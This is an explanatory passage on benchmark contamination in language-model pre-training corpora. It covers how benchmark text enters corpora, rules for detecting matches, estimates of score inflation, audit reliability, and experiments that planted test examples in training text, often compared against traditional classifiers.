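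A broad corpus can also contain the specialist text a task needs. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed one type of source at a time from a large mixed corpus and pre-trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. Performance on academic questions did not fall when they removed academic papers, but it fell by 5.9% when they removed the general web crawl. The crawl made up over a quarter of the corpus, and they suspect that it covers many academic topics.

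Their experiments with filters are closer to ordinary classification. They scored web pages for toxicity, removed the most toxic 39%, pre-trained a model on the rest, and fine-tuned it to detect hate speech. On the hardest test, this filtering lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. Removing the *least* toxic 8% instead raised it to 85.7.

A smaller corpus can't explain that drop, because a quality filter that removed more than half of the pages raised the score on the same test from 83.5 to 86.6. That gain is less certain than the loss from the toxicity filter, since two sets of results for the unfiltered corpus differ by up to 1.9 points on another test. Still, the pre-training corpus evidently had to include examples of the kind of language the model later had to recognise, and fine-tuning didn't make up for their absence.

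### Old text and new text

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of age by pre-training four models on versions of a web corpus that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from every period. Four of the five tasks were classification: identifying the newspaper that published an article, the political affiliation behind a tweet, the type of a name in a tweet, and which of two conferences published a paper.

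To isolate the effect of the corpus, Longpre and colleagues compared only models with the same fine-tuning and test years. Averaged over the four classification tasks, scores fell by about 0.3 points for each year between the corpus and the test, and by about 2.8 points for each year between the labelled examples and the test. With the fifth task, summarising news, the averages are 0.4 and 2.8.

The newspaper task shows how the two kinds of mismatch combine. These are percentage accuracies on articles from 2016.

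| Corpus ends in | Labelled articles from 2012 | Labelled articles from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| 2016 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| 2019 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| 2022 | 73.9 | 86.1 |

Labels from the right year added about 12 points whichever corpus was used, so updating the labels should come first when the budget is limited. But even after fine-tuning on 2016 articles, the model pre-trained on the 2016 corpus scored 4.8 points higher than the one pre-trained on the 2019 corpus.

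The matching corpus's advantage may not come only from its age. An article from 2016 is more likely to be in a 2016 crawl than in a much later one, so some of the advantage could come from contamination. The crawl also changed. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), the number of websites in the three web corpora studied doubled or tripled in 2017, when the organisation behind the crawl expanded its coverage.

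Thomas and colleagues pre-trained a separate model on each year's web text. Prediction loss rose smoothly with the number of years between the corpus and the test text, and rose faster when the corpus was older than the test text. Longpre and colleagues found the same asymmetry in task scores. This is a disadvantage for users, who apply models to text written after the corpus.

A traditional classifier has no pre-training corpus to go out of date, although its labels age just as a pre-trained classifier's do. If a pre-trained classifier kept losing a third of a point for each year its corpus aged, a ten-year-old corpus would lower its score by around three points. That is close to RoBERTa's average lead over the SVM on the longer texts in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark. But the loss may be smaller for models of BERT's size. A model with 20 million parameters lost less than 0.1 points per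 year, and BERT's size is between that and the 1.5 billion parameters of the larger models.

### Selecting text that resembles a benchmark

The clearest evidence that resemblance can raise benchmark scores comes from choosing a corpus for that purpose. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark's vocabulary with

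cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, P(w) is the corresponding share in the corpus, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. The value is low when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. Across four corpora, the ones with lower values generally produced more accurate models on each of ten benchmarks.

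Those corpora also differed in quality and style, so Kim and colleagues next used a single web corpus. They ranked its documents by their effect on the cross-entropy with seven benchmarks, mostly on science and common sense, and kept the top 20%. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens of either the selected text or a random sample.

| Corpus | Cross-entropy (bits) | Accuracy on the seven target benchmarks | Accuracy on four others |
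|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 11.17 | 58.9 | 46.6 |
| Selected to resemble the targets | 10.92 | 62.5 | 46.2 |

A reduction of 0.25 bits means that the benchmarks' words became about 19% more frequent, on a geometric average weighted by how often each word appears in the benchmarks. This small shift raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the target benchmarks but did not improve it on the other four.

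To check for contamination, Kim and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks, then selected documents again and retrained. With the same random seed, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4, so exact matches can't account for most of the original gain. Semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words, could have survived the removal.

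Pre-training text chosen to resemble the wrong tasks led to lower accuracy than random text. Among larger models, those trained on text resembling three other benchmarks had an accuracy of 61.3% on the original seven benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for random text and 66.3% for text resembling the original seven.

These models all answered questions by choosing the most probable option, without being fine-tuned as classifiers or given labelled examples. Fine-tuning would teach a model some of the task's vocabulary and might shrink the effect, but Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni's results suggest that some of the effect would remain when there are few labels.

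### How resemblance helps without a leak

If someone adds a million film reviews to a corpus, none of them from the benchmark, the network fills many more blanks in sentences about plots and acting during pre-training. In these reviews, "unpredictable" appears next to "gripping" more often than next to "faulty", so the network's vectors for the word in film reviews move closer to those for praise. As in the "appalling" example, the classifier can then correctly label a test review containing the word after training on a few labelled reviews, even though the test review was not in the corpus.

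Saunshi and colleagues' theorem includes the same effect. Raising γ, the corpus's coverage of the task's text, from 0.001 to 0.004 halves the part of the bound that comes from prediction errors, even if the model is no better at predicting words on average.

Unlike a gain from memorised answers, this gain extends to other text that is similar to the benchmark's. But if a pre-trained classifier has to sort a shipyard's maintenance notes, which resemble neither the benchmark nor the corpus, its benchmark score will overestimate its accuracy, even if no test examples leaked. Traditional classifiers don't get this gain from a corpus, so the pre-trained classifier's lead is likely to be smaller on the notes than on the benchmark.

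The advantage of pre-training probably won't vanish. In Krishna and colleagues' control experiment, pre-training on small random samples of Wikipedia gave most of the benefit of standard pre-training, even on tasks whose text was quite different, though still in fairly ordinary English. The owner of the notes can check what share of their n-grams appears in a sample of the corpus, and compare it with the share for the benchmark. If the share is much lower for the notes, further pre-training on unlabelled notes is worth trying. In Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni's three examples above, continuing BERT's pre-training on the task's own text added 4.6 to 5.7 points.

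## Searching pre-training corpora for benchmark text

Many public corpora contain benchmark texts, though probably none contains a shipyard's maintenance notes. Anyone with a copy of a corpus can search it for benchmark texts, but deciding what counts as a match takes some care.

### How benchmark text gets into a corpus

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) describe two ways benchmark text enters a pre-training corpus. A crawler collects either the web pages that supplied the benchmark's text or a copy of the finished dataset that someone uploaded. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced some individual matches and found two more ways. Online quizzes reuse a benchmark's questions, and papers and blog posts print a few items as examples.

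The plainest case is a benchmark made from Wikipedia, such as DBPedia14 or PAWS, because BERT's corpus included the same encyclopedia. The overlap is unlikely to be complete, though. Articles change over time, and in PAWS the second sentence of a pair is usually a machine-altered version of the first. Devlin and colleagues also kept only Wikipedia's running text and dropped its lists, tables and headings, so BERT would rarely have processed anything like a DBPedia14 label alongside the article. (An article that opens by calling its subject a shipping company gives the topic away, but that clue is in the test text too, where a support vector machine can use it.)

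In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) call contamination "derivative" when the corpus contains a benchmark's source material but the benchmark itself never leaked. To identify it, they ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Keeping DBPedia14's test set private would not have, because BERT would still have trained on the Wikipedia articles used to build it.

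### One sentence under five search rules

Dodge and colleagues require the whole test text to match, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used a much looser rule. It flagged an item if the corpus contained any run of 8 to 13 words from it, with the exact length depending on the benchmark.

Other teams calculate how much of an item the corpus contains. Google flagged items for its PaLM model if more than 70% of their runs were in the corpus, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and search the corpus for every string. They call an item clean if the corpus contains less than 20% of its strings, dirty if it contains at least 80%, and suspicious in between. Singh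 and colleagues propose measuring only the longest shared run, so that scattered common phrases don't add up to a match.

Suppose a test sentence reads "The script is appalling, but the songs are good enough to keep a patient audience awake." The corpus contains the same sentence with "sleepy" in place of "patient".

| Rule | Result for this sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text must match | One word differs | Clean |
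| At least one shared run of eight words | Six shared runs | Contaminated |
| More than 70% of eight-word runs shared | 6 of 9, or 67% | Clean |
| Share of 50-character strings found | 4 of 7, or 57% | Suspicious |
| Longest shared run as a share of the text | 13 of 16 words, or 81% | Contaminated at the usual thresholds, which are below 25% |

For tasks with two input texts, researchers must also decide whether both texts have to appear in the same document. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, count a test example as contaminated only if a single document contains all of its texts. If the sentence above were half of a pair and the other half appeared on a different web page, the example would be clean by this rule. Dodge and colleagues would report a match rate for each half.

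A contamination rate means little without the rule used to compute it. HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a scene. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of its items against the Pile, a public corpus of about 1.3 TB, and found none that were contaminated. Singh and colleagues searched the same corpus for runs of eight tokens shared with HellaSwag, set a low threshold, and reported substantial contamination.

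### Matches in the C4 corpus

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the test texts of GLUE. C4 is a filtered snapshot of the web from April 2019 with 156 billion tokens, and Google had used it to train its T5 model. The table gives the percentage of test texts with an exact match in C4.

| Test text | Task | Found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences | Sentiment of film reviews | 11.0 |
| CoLA, sentences | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 14.4 |
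| MNLI, first sentences (premises) | Whether the second sentence follows from the first | 15.2 |
| MNLI, second sentences | As above | 14.2 |
| QNLI, sentences | Whether a sentence answers a question | 53.6 |
| QNLI, questions | As above | 1.8 |

QNLI's sentences matched text in C4 far more often than its questions did. The sentences come from Wikipedia, which is well represented in C4, while annotators wrote the questions themselves. If C4 had contained a copy of the dataset, the questions would have matched about as often as the sentences, so the overlap must come almost entirely from the source articles. BERT was trained on all of English Wikipedia, so its training data presumably contained an even larger share of the sentences.

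All these matches are text without labels. Dodge and colleagues found no labelled copies of the datasets in C4. They found up to 24.9% of the target texts for some summarisation tasks, where the correct answer is itself a published text. A web page with a film review is unlikely to include a label such as "positive". It may show a star rating, but an exact match on the review text wouldn't detect that.

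RoBERTa scored 82% on SST-2 without pre-training in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and pre-training added nearly twelve points. If 11% of the test sentences had been in its pre-training corpus, and exposure alone had raised accuracy on those sentences from 82% to 100%, the matches would account for roughly two of those points (0.11 × 18). The true effect should be much smaller, because the corpus text is unlabelled. However, the 11% match rate comes from a different corpus, and exact matching misses altered copies.

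The same calculation would allow a much larger gain on QNLI, where over half the sentences matched. But each QNLI label records whether a sentence answers a particular question, so a network that had memorised the sentence would still have to compare it with the question.

Dodge and colleagues consider unlabelled text from a benchmark's *training* set mostly harmless for classification, since developers sometimes pre-train on it deliberately. They make an exception for models tested with few or no labelled examples. Such a test is supposed to measure performance on an unfamiliar task, and it doesn't if the model has already processed the task's text.

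### Other corpora and newer crawls

Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora, including C4 and the Pile, for the test sets of 82 datasets. For 67 of them, fewer than 5% of test examples appeared in any of the four. Some of the other 15 were heavily contaminated. RedPajama, a public imitation of the corpus used to train Meta's first Llama models, contained more than half of the test examples for each of eight datasets, including every example from COPA, a small test of cause and effect.

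The result for the 67 datasets is reassuring about benchmarks in general, but it doesn't cover single-text classification tasks like SST-2 and IMDb, because Elazar and colleagues included only datasets with at least two input texts. They describe the 67 as not found, but their cut-off for reporting was 5%, so a few examples from some of these datasets may still be present.

Xu and colleagues extended the search to newer and larger collections. They built a compressed index of 46 TB of text, which let them look up any string within seconds, and checked 24 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of dirty items in four of them: MMLU (exam questions), SQuAD (reading comprehension), ARC-Easy (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic problems). DCLM is a 17 TB corpus of filtered web pages.

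| Benchmark | The Pile, to 2020 | DCLM, to 2022 | Web crawl, January 2025 | Web crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

The rates don't always rise with time. DCLM, which draws on many years of crawls, has higher rates than either 2025 crawl on three of the four benchmarks. The rate for SQuAD was 2.7% in one crawl and 33.0% in the next, so a model's exposure to a benchmark can depend on which months of web text its developers used.

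Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items, and most came with their answers. In DCLM, 83% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30% had no answer. This contamination is far worse than the unlabelled matches in C4, probably because a web page with a quiz question usually prints the answer as well. None of the 24 benchmarks is about sentiment or topic, so these rates are a poor guide to contamination in text classification.

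### Comparing matched and unmatched items

Finding a test item in the corpus doesn't show that it changed the model's score. To estimate the effect, researchers usually remove the matched items from the benchmark and see how far the score falls. Singh and colleagues call this the estimated performance gain:

gain = score on all items − score on unmatched items

If c is the share of items that match, simple algebra turns this into

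gain = c × (score on matched items − score on unmatched items)

In an early search of this kind, the GPT-3 paper flagged 29% of the items in PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, as possibly contaminated. The model scored 3 points lower on the unflagged items than on the full set, so it must have scored about 10 points higher on the flagged items than on the unflagged ones. Across all its benchmarks, the paper concluded that either its rule flagged far too much or contamination had little effect.

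Singh and colleagues think earlier analyses underestimated the effect because their rules missed real matches. They tested four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Searching for runs longer than eight tokens, or ignoring text that occurred only once in the corpus, left out items on which the models did unusually well. With the longest-match rule, they found significant gains on ten benchmarks. The largest was about 25 points, for the biggest Llama 1 model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

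Meta used a similar method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It flagged 85% of HellaSwag and estimated a gain of 14 to 15 points across three model sizes. It also flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, but estimated a gain of only one or two points, so high overlap evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain. For MMLU, the method flagged so many items that too few were left for a comparison. Meta acknowledges that any such method produces false positives and false negatives.

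The basic weakness of these estimates is that matched items may be easier. A review sentence like "one of the best films of the year" appears all over the web, and almost any classifier will label it correctly. Suppose 20% of a test set's sentences are like this, and a classifier gets 98% of them right but only 93% of the rest. The estimated gain from exposure would be 0.2 × 5, or one point, even if exposure made no difference.

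The choice of threshold can make this worse. Both Singh and colleagues and Meta set the threshold separately for each benchmark, favouring values that gave a large and statistically significant gain. Singh and colleagues warn that searching through unsuitable rules could select one that simply flags easy items. They also suspect a problem with HellaSwag and PIQA, where the model chooses the answer it assigns the highest probability. Common phrases in the correct answer could raise its probability even if the model saw them on unrelated pages.

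A traditional classifier could help separate difficulty from exposure, because it has no pre-training corpus. If BERT scores 98% on matched reviews and 93% on unmatched ones, and a support vector machine scores 84% and 79%, the matched reviews are probably easier. If the support vector machine scores 80% and 79%, difficulty explains only about one point of BERT's five-point gap. This check is imperfect, since some sentences may be easy for BERT and hard for a word-count model. Singh and colleagues and Meta compare only language models, and most of their benchmarks are questions that a word-count classifier couldn't answer. SST-2 would be a suitable benchmark for this test, with C4 as the corpus.

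Singh and colleagues accept that their results are correlational. Measuring the effect directly means training models with and without the test examples, which is expensive for large models.

### Undisclosed corpora and clean audits

These searches require access to the corpus, which the developers of most current models don't publish. Angulo and colleagues argue that contamination for such models should often be recorded as "unknown". This makes comparisons of traditional classifiers with prompted models especially hard to interpret. For example, Sada and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised Amazon reviews but couldn't check without its corpus.

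Outsiders can search public web text instead and hope that it resembles the hidden corpus. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for Llama 2 and flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag, compared with the 8.4% that Meta had reported from the real corpus. For MMLU, it flagged 8.7%, compared with Meta's 11%. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, but they suggest that this approach can give a reasonable estimate for a model trained mainly on public text.

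Researchers can also look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models and found that they gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases. One experiment applied each method to four models trained on the Pile, using 2,000 documents from the training or test portion of four parts of that corpus.

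The best method was right in 28 of 32 cases. It compares the model's predictions on the suspect text with its predictions on similar text that the model certainly never processed. Auditors of a public benchmark rarely have such text, and when the two sets differ in style, the method can falsely report contamination. A second method generates its own comparison text and was right in 12 cases. The third checks whether the model becomes less confident about an example after being shown another from the same dataset. It flagged training and test documents alike, so it was right in half the cases. This is a serious fault in an audit because exposure to a benchmark's test set is a much bigger problem than exposure to its training set.

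A clean result can also mean that the audit was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive an approximate formula for the smallest share of contaminated items that an audit can reliably detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486/(e√m)

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the average difference in detector score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The constant corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real contamination. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, so if seen and unseen sentences differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest detectable share is about 29%. Dodge and colleagues found 11% of SST-2 in C4. By the same approximation, an audit would miss contamination at that level about three times out of four.

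Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small audits, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A difference of 0.2 may be optimistic. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that tests for whether a model trained on a particular text perform close to chance when the seen and unseen texts are properly comparable. Braun's method, which looks for traces of exposure in a model's internal activations, found no contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

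Finding no contamination in an audit of a model's behaviour is weak evidence that there was none, unless the auditor can show that the same test would have detected a realistic amount. Finding no matches in a search of the corpus is stronger evidence, but it shows only that no text met the chosen rule. Any search for shared runs of words can miss text that restates a benchmark item in different words.

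A traditional classifier trained from scratch avoids most of these difficulties if it uses plain word counts rather than word vectors that someone else trained on web text. Its user has all of its training text and can search it for test examples in minutes. That search is still worth doing, because Kanatov and colleagues found duplicates in their bug reports.

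## Planting test examples in the training text

Researchers can measure how exposure to test examples affects a model's scores by planting some of them in the training text. They choose the examples at random, train a model on the text, and compare its scores on the planted examples with its scores on the ones they left out. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be about equally hard, whereas test examples that already appear in a corpus may be easier than the rest.

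### Labelled copies

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) ran the experiment closest to ordinary text classification. They pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with sentences from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. Each planted sentence was followed by its label, as in "I love it! 1". They planted 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, and left out another 1,000 test sentences. They then fine-tuned BERT on the 1,000 training sentences in the usual way.

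They took two measurements, one before fine-tuning and one after:

memorisation = accuracy at filling in the label (seen − unseen)

exploitation = accuracy at classifying the sentence (seen − unseen)

For the first, they put a blank where the label would be and checked which of the five labels BERT gave the highest probability.

With 200 copies of the data in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. These large effects came from heavy contamination, since by a rough count the planted sentences made up more than a tenth of the training text. BERT was trained to predict the usual 15% of tokens, so it had to predict the label of each planted sentence about 30 times. When Magar and Schwartz raised that percentage for the labels alone, both measures rose.

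With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation was under 1 point. BERT could still fill in many of the planted labels, but after fine-tuning it classified the planted sentences hardly any better than the others. Where memorisation was 10 points or less, there was no exploitation.

Several details of the training changed the result:

- **Timing.** Planting the sentences in the first third of pre-training gave up to 17 points of exploitation, while planting them in the last third gave none. Part of the reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment and normally shrinks during training. With a constant learning rate, late planting had more effect.
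- **Batch size.** This is the number of texts the network processes before each adjustment. With batches of two, exploitation was 14 points, and it fell as the batches grew. The main experiments used batches of 32 so that the model would fit on one graphics card. Real pre-training uses far larger ones.
- **Model size.** The larger BERT generally memorised more. In the smaller BERT, exploitation started at 2 to 6 points and faded as the amount of Wikipedia text grew. In the larger one it appeared only at 300 million tokens and then rose to between 2 and 4 points. More clean text therefore doesn't always reduce exploitation, at least at this scale.

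These classifiers were also much less accurate than standard pre-trained BERT. On the two-class version of the film-review data, the smaller BERT classified at most 76.5% of the unseen sentences correctly, compared with 87.2% for standard BERT after the same fine-tuning. Memorised labels can raise accuracy more for a classifier that gets a quarter of the answers wrong than for one that gets 93% right, for which exploitation can't exceed seven points. Magar and Schwartz also found that exploitation depended on the random seed used in fine-tuning. Of the three seeds with the most exploitation, two were among the three with the lowest accuracy on unseen sentences.

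The number of copies in a corpus can understate how many times a model sees the test examples, because training may pass through the corpus more than once. In another experiment, Magar and Schwartz continued the pre-training of standard BERT on text that included SST-5. Ten copies gave 2.1 points of exploitation after one pass through the text and 6.9 after five passes, close to the 7.7 points from 50 copies in a single pass. BERT's original training went through its corpus about 40 times, so the model would have seen a single leaked copy about 40 times. But that corpus had 3.3 billion words, more than 50 times the 60 million tokens in the experiment with the largest effect.

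### Larger models and more text

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks, mostly about science, common sense and general knowledge. They had found near-duplicate questions in all the common benchmarks, and removed them first so that a planted question could not give away the answer to one they had left out. They tested the models without fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using limited computing power well.

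| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Planting four copies of the test examples added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. The effect weakens as the amount of training text grows, and many recent models train on far more than the standard 20 tokens per parameter. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the standard amount of text but made no measurable difference at 15 times the standard amount.

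The models evidently forget the planted questions as training continues. When Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions early and then trained the smallest model on five times the standard amount of text, all of it fresh, even the effect of 144 copies disappeared. They also planted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training.

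This seems to contradict Magar and Schwartz, who found the most exploitation when test examples were planted early in training. Their training runs were very short, so little new text followed the planted sentences, which probably explains the difference. They also measured exploitation after fine-tuning, which Bordt and colleagues did not do.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect of dilution in larger models. They trained pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters, identical except that one of each pair had book passages, biographies and test sets planted in its training text. Memorisation depended on how often a planted text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a text that appeared once was memorised more strongly in a corpus of 100 billion tokens than in one of 500 billion. This ratio is probably not the only factor, because when Magar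 and Schwartz increased the planted text and the Wikipedia text in proportion, memorisation still rose.

### Unlabelled copies

All these experiments planted test examples together with their labels. Dodge and colleagues found matches for film reviews in C4, but without labels, so experiments with unlabelled text are a better guide to contamination in text classification.

The most thorough is *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, by Kush Dubey. Each trial draws three random samples from one classification dataset: 50 or 100 labelled texts for fine-tuning, between 50 and 500 test texts, and an equal number of extra texts without labels. Dubey then builds three classifiers from the same pre-trained model. The first goes straight to fine-tuning. The second continues pre-training on the extra texts before fine-tuning, and the third does so on the test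 texts with their labels removed. All three have the same labelled examples and the same test. Two subtractions separate the effects:

benefit of pre-training on similar text = accuracy of the second − accuracy of the first

benefit of seeing the test text itself = accuracy of the third − accuracy of the second

Dubey ran 20 to 100 trials for each of 25 tasks at every sample size, which produced 81,000 fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 classifiers. The tasks include news topics, spam, film reviews and hate speech. Further pre-training on similar text raised average accuracy across the tasks by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the sample sizes. Using the test text instead changed average accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points. When Dubey averaged over the models and sample sizes for each task, the test text raised accuracy on 12 tasks and lowered it on 13, always by less than a point.

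In a second experiment, GPT-2 trained on the unlabelled texts twice instead of once. This lowered its prediction loss on those texts by 20% but made the final classifiers worse, by about the same amount whether or not the texts came from the test set.

Dubey also tested Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, without any labelled examples. Dubey continued the model's pre-training on prompts that contained a text, an instruction and the list of possible classes, but no answer. This raised accuracy, and again there was no detectable difference between using prompts from the test set and using other prompts. Accuracy was higher with the test-set prompts on 12 tasks and lower on 13. Mistral's original corpus may already have contained some of these datasets, which could have hidden an effect.

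The many repetitions were necessary. Dubey calculated that an experiment with one trial per task would have had a 47% chance of showing a significant effect in either direction. A single comparison of a contaminated and an uncontaminated classifier is therefore weak evidence when labels are scarce.

Dubey also tried a published contamination test on two Mistral models, using AG News. The test looks for signs of exposure in a model's behaviour. It correctly flagged the model that had trained on the unlabelled test text, but that model was no more accurate than the other. An audit can therefore detect exposure correctly even when the benchmark score is not inflated.

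Dubey's experiments all add a little more pre-training to a finished language model, so they don't cover test text that was in the original corpus. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, planted test text during the initial pre-training of a small GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, a clean model scored 48.3%, one that had seen the sentences scored 54.9%, and one that had also seen the labels scored 51.0%. These scores are hard to use because the models had no fine-tuning and 55.8% of the sentences were positive, so always answering "positive" would have beaten all three. On SQuAD, the F1 score rose from 9.1 for the clean model to 9.8 with the text alone and 11.5 with the answers, which at least fits the idea that answers matter more than text.

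Researchers disagree about whether exposure to unlabelled test text counts as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, say that it doesn't, since it gives no information about the correct labels. In their own experiments, they planted answers but included the same control as Dubey's, a model trained on similar examples from outside the test set. In summarising chat conversations, GPT-2 Large scored 25.8 on a measure of overlap with the reference summaries. Further pre-training on similar conversations and their summaries raised this to 26.4, and using the test conversations and summaries raised it to 27.0. About half of the gain therefore came from familiarity with the kind of text, even when the answers were included. On question answering, training on the test items often gave a clearer extra benefit.

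### Reworded copies

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a reworded training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, a problem in the programming benchmark MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In a training corpus, they found a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

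The researchers searched part of the text used to train Olmo 3, a language model with a public corpus. Software first picked out the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers normally filter out duplicates by searching for shared runs of words, but the best of these standard filters caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

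Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned a more general skill. MuSR contains reasoning problems set in short stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
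|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Regenerated copies | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

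On MuSR, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points on problems it had never trained on in any form. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because accuracy improved on the rest of MuSR but not on a related benchmark. The evidence that it is shallow is thin, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on reworded copies of MBPP problems raised the score on a related benchmark by almost 12 points, which looks more like real progress in programming. Training on paraphrases did not help on ZebraLogic, but Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic's test set.

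These fine-tuning sets consisted entirely of duplicates. To test a more realistic rate, the researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given test item. They then mixed four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR problems into 10,000 training examples. In all three models they tried, accuracy on the held-out problems ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. In Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the cleanly trained model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during fine-tuning. The duplication rate also came from a different benchmark, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's corpus.

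Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found almost the opposite. They planted the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, up to 3,162 times in the pre-training text of small models. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any problems. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply. But when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than that of models trained without the planted test set.

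Schaeffer and colleagues planted the original problems and tested reworded ones, while Spiesberger and colleagues mostly did the reverse. Their results come closest to conflicting on exact copies, which helped with other problems on MuSR but not on MATH.

The difference in the models probably explains this. Olmo 3 has seven billion parameters and could already solve two-thirds of the MuSR problems, so a few hundred worked solutions from a stronger model may have been enough to improve its approach. The largest model in the MATH experiment had 344 million parameters and no measurable ability in competition mathematics, so it had little existing skill to improve. A small improvement in its reasoning also would not have shown in scores this close to zero. The MBPP results fall in between, since exact copies added 17 points on the planted problems and only 2 on the others. In *Hubble*, too, planting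 some items from a benchmark mostly failed to help with the rest. The findings are compatible, but nobody can yet predict which pattern a given model and benchmark will show.

Gains on held-out items are less of a concern for fine-tuned text classifiers. Any classifier that trains on thousands of labelled reviews from a benchmark learns the benchmark's patterns, and a support vector machine trains on the same reviews. Comparing a traditional classifier with a model prompted without labelled examples is less fair. If the prompted model's corpus contained many Amazon reviews with star ratings, the model has in effect trained on the task, even if none of the test reviews was among them.

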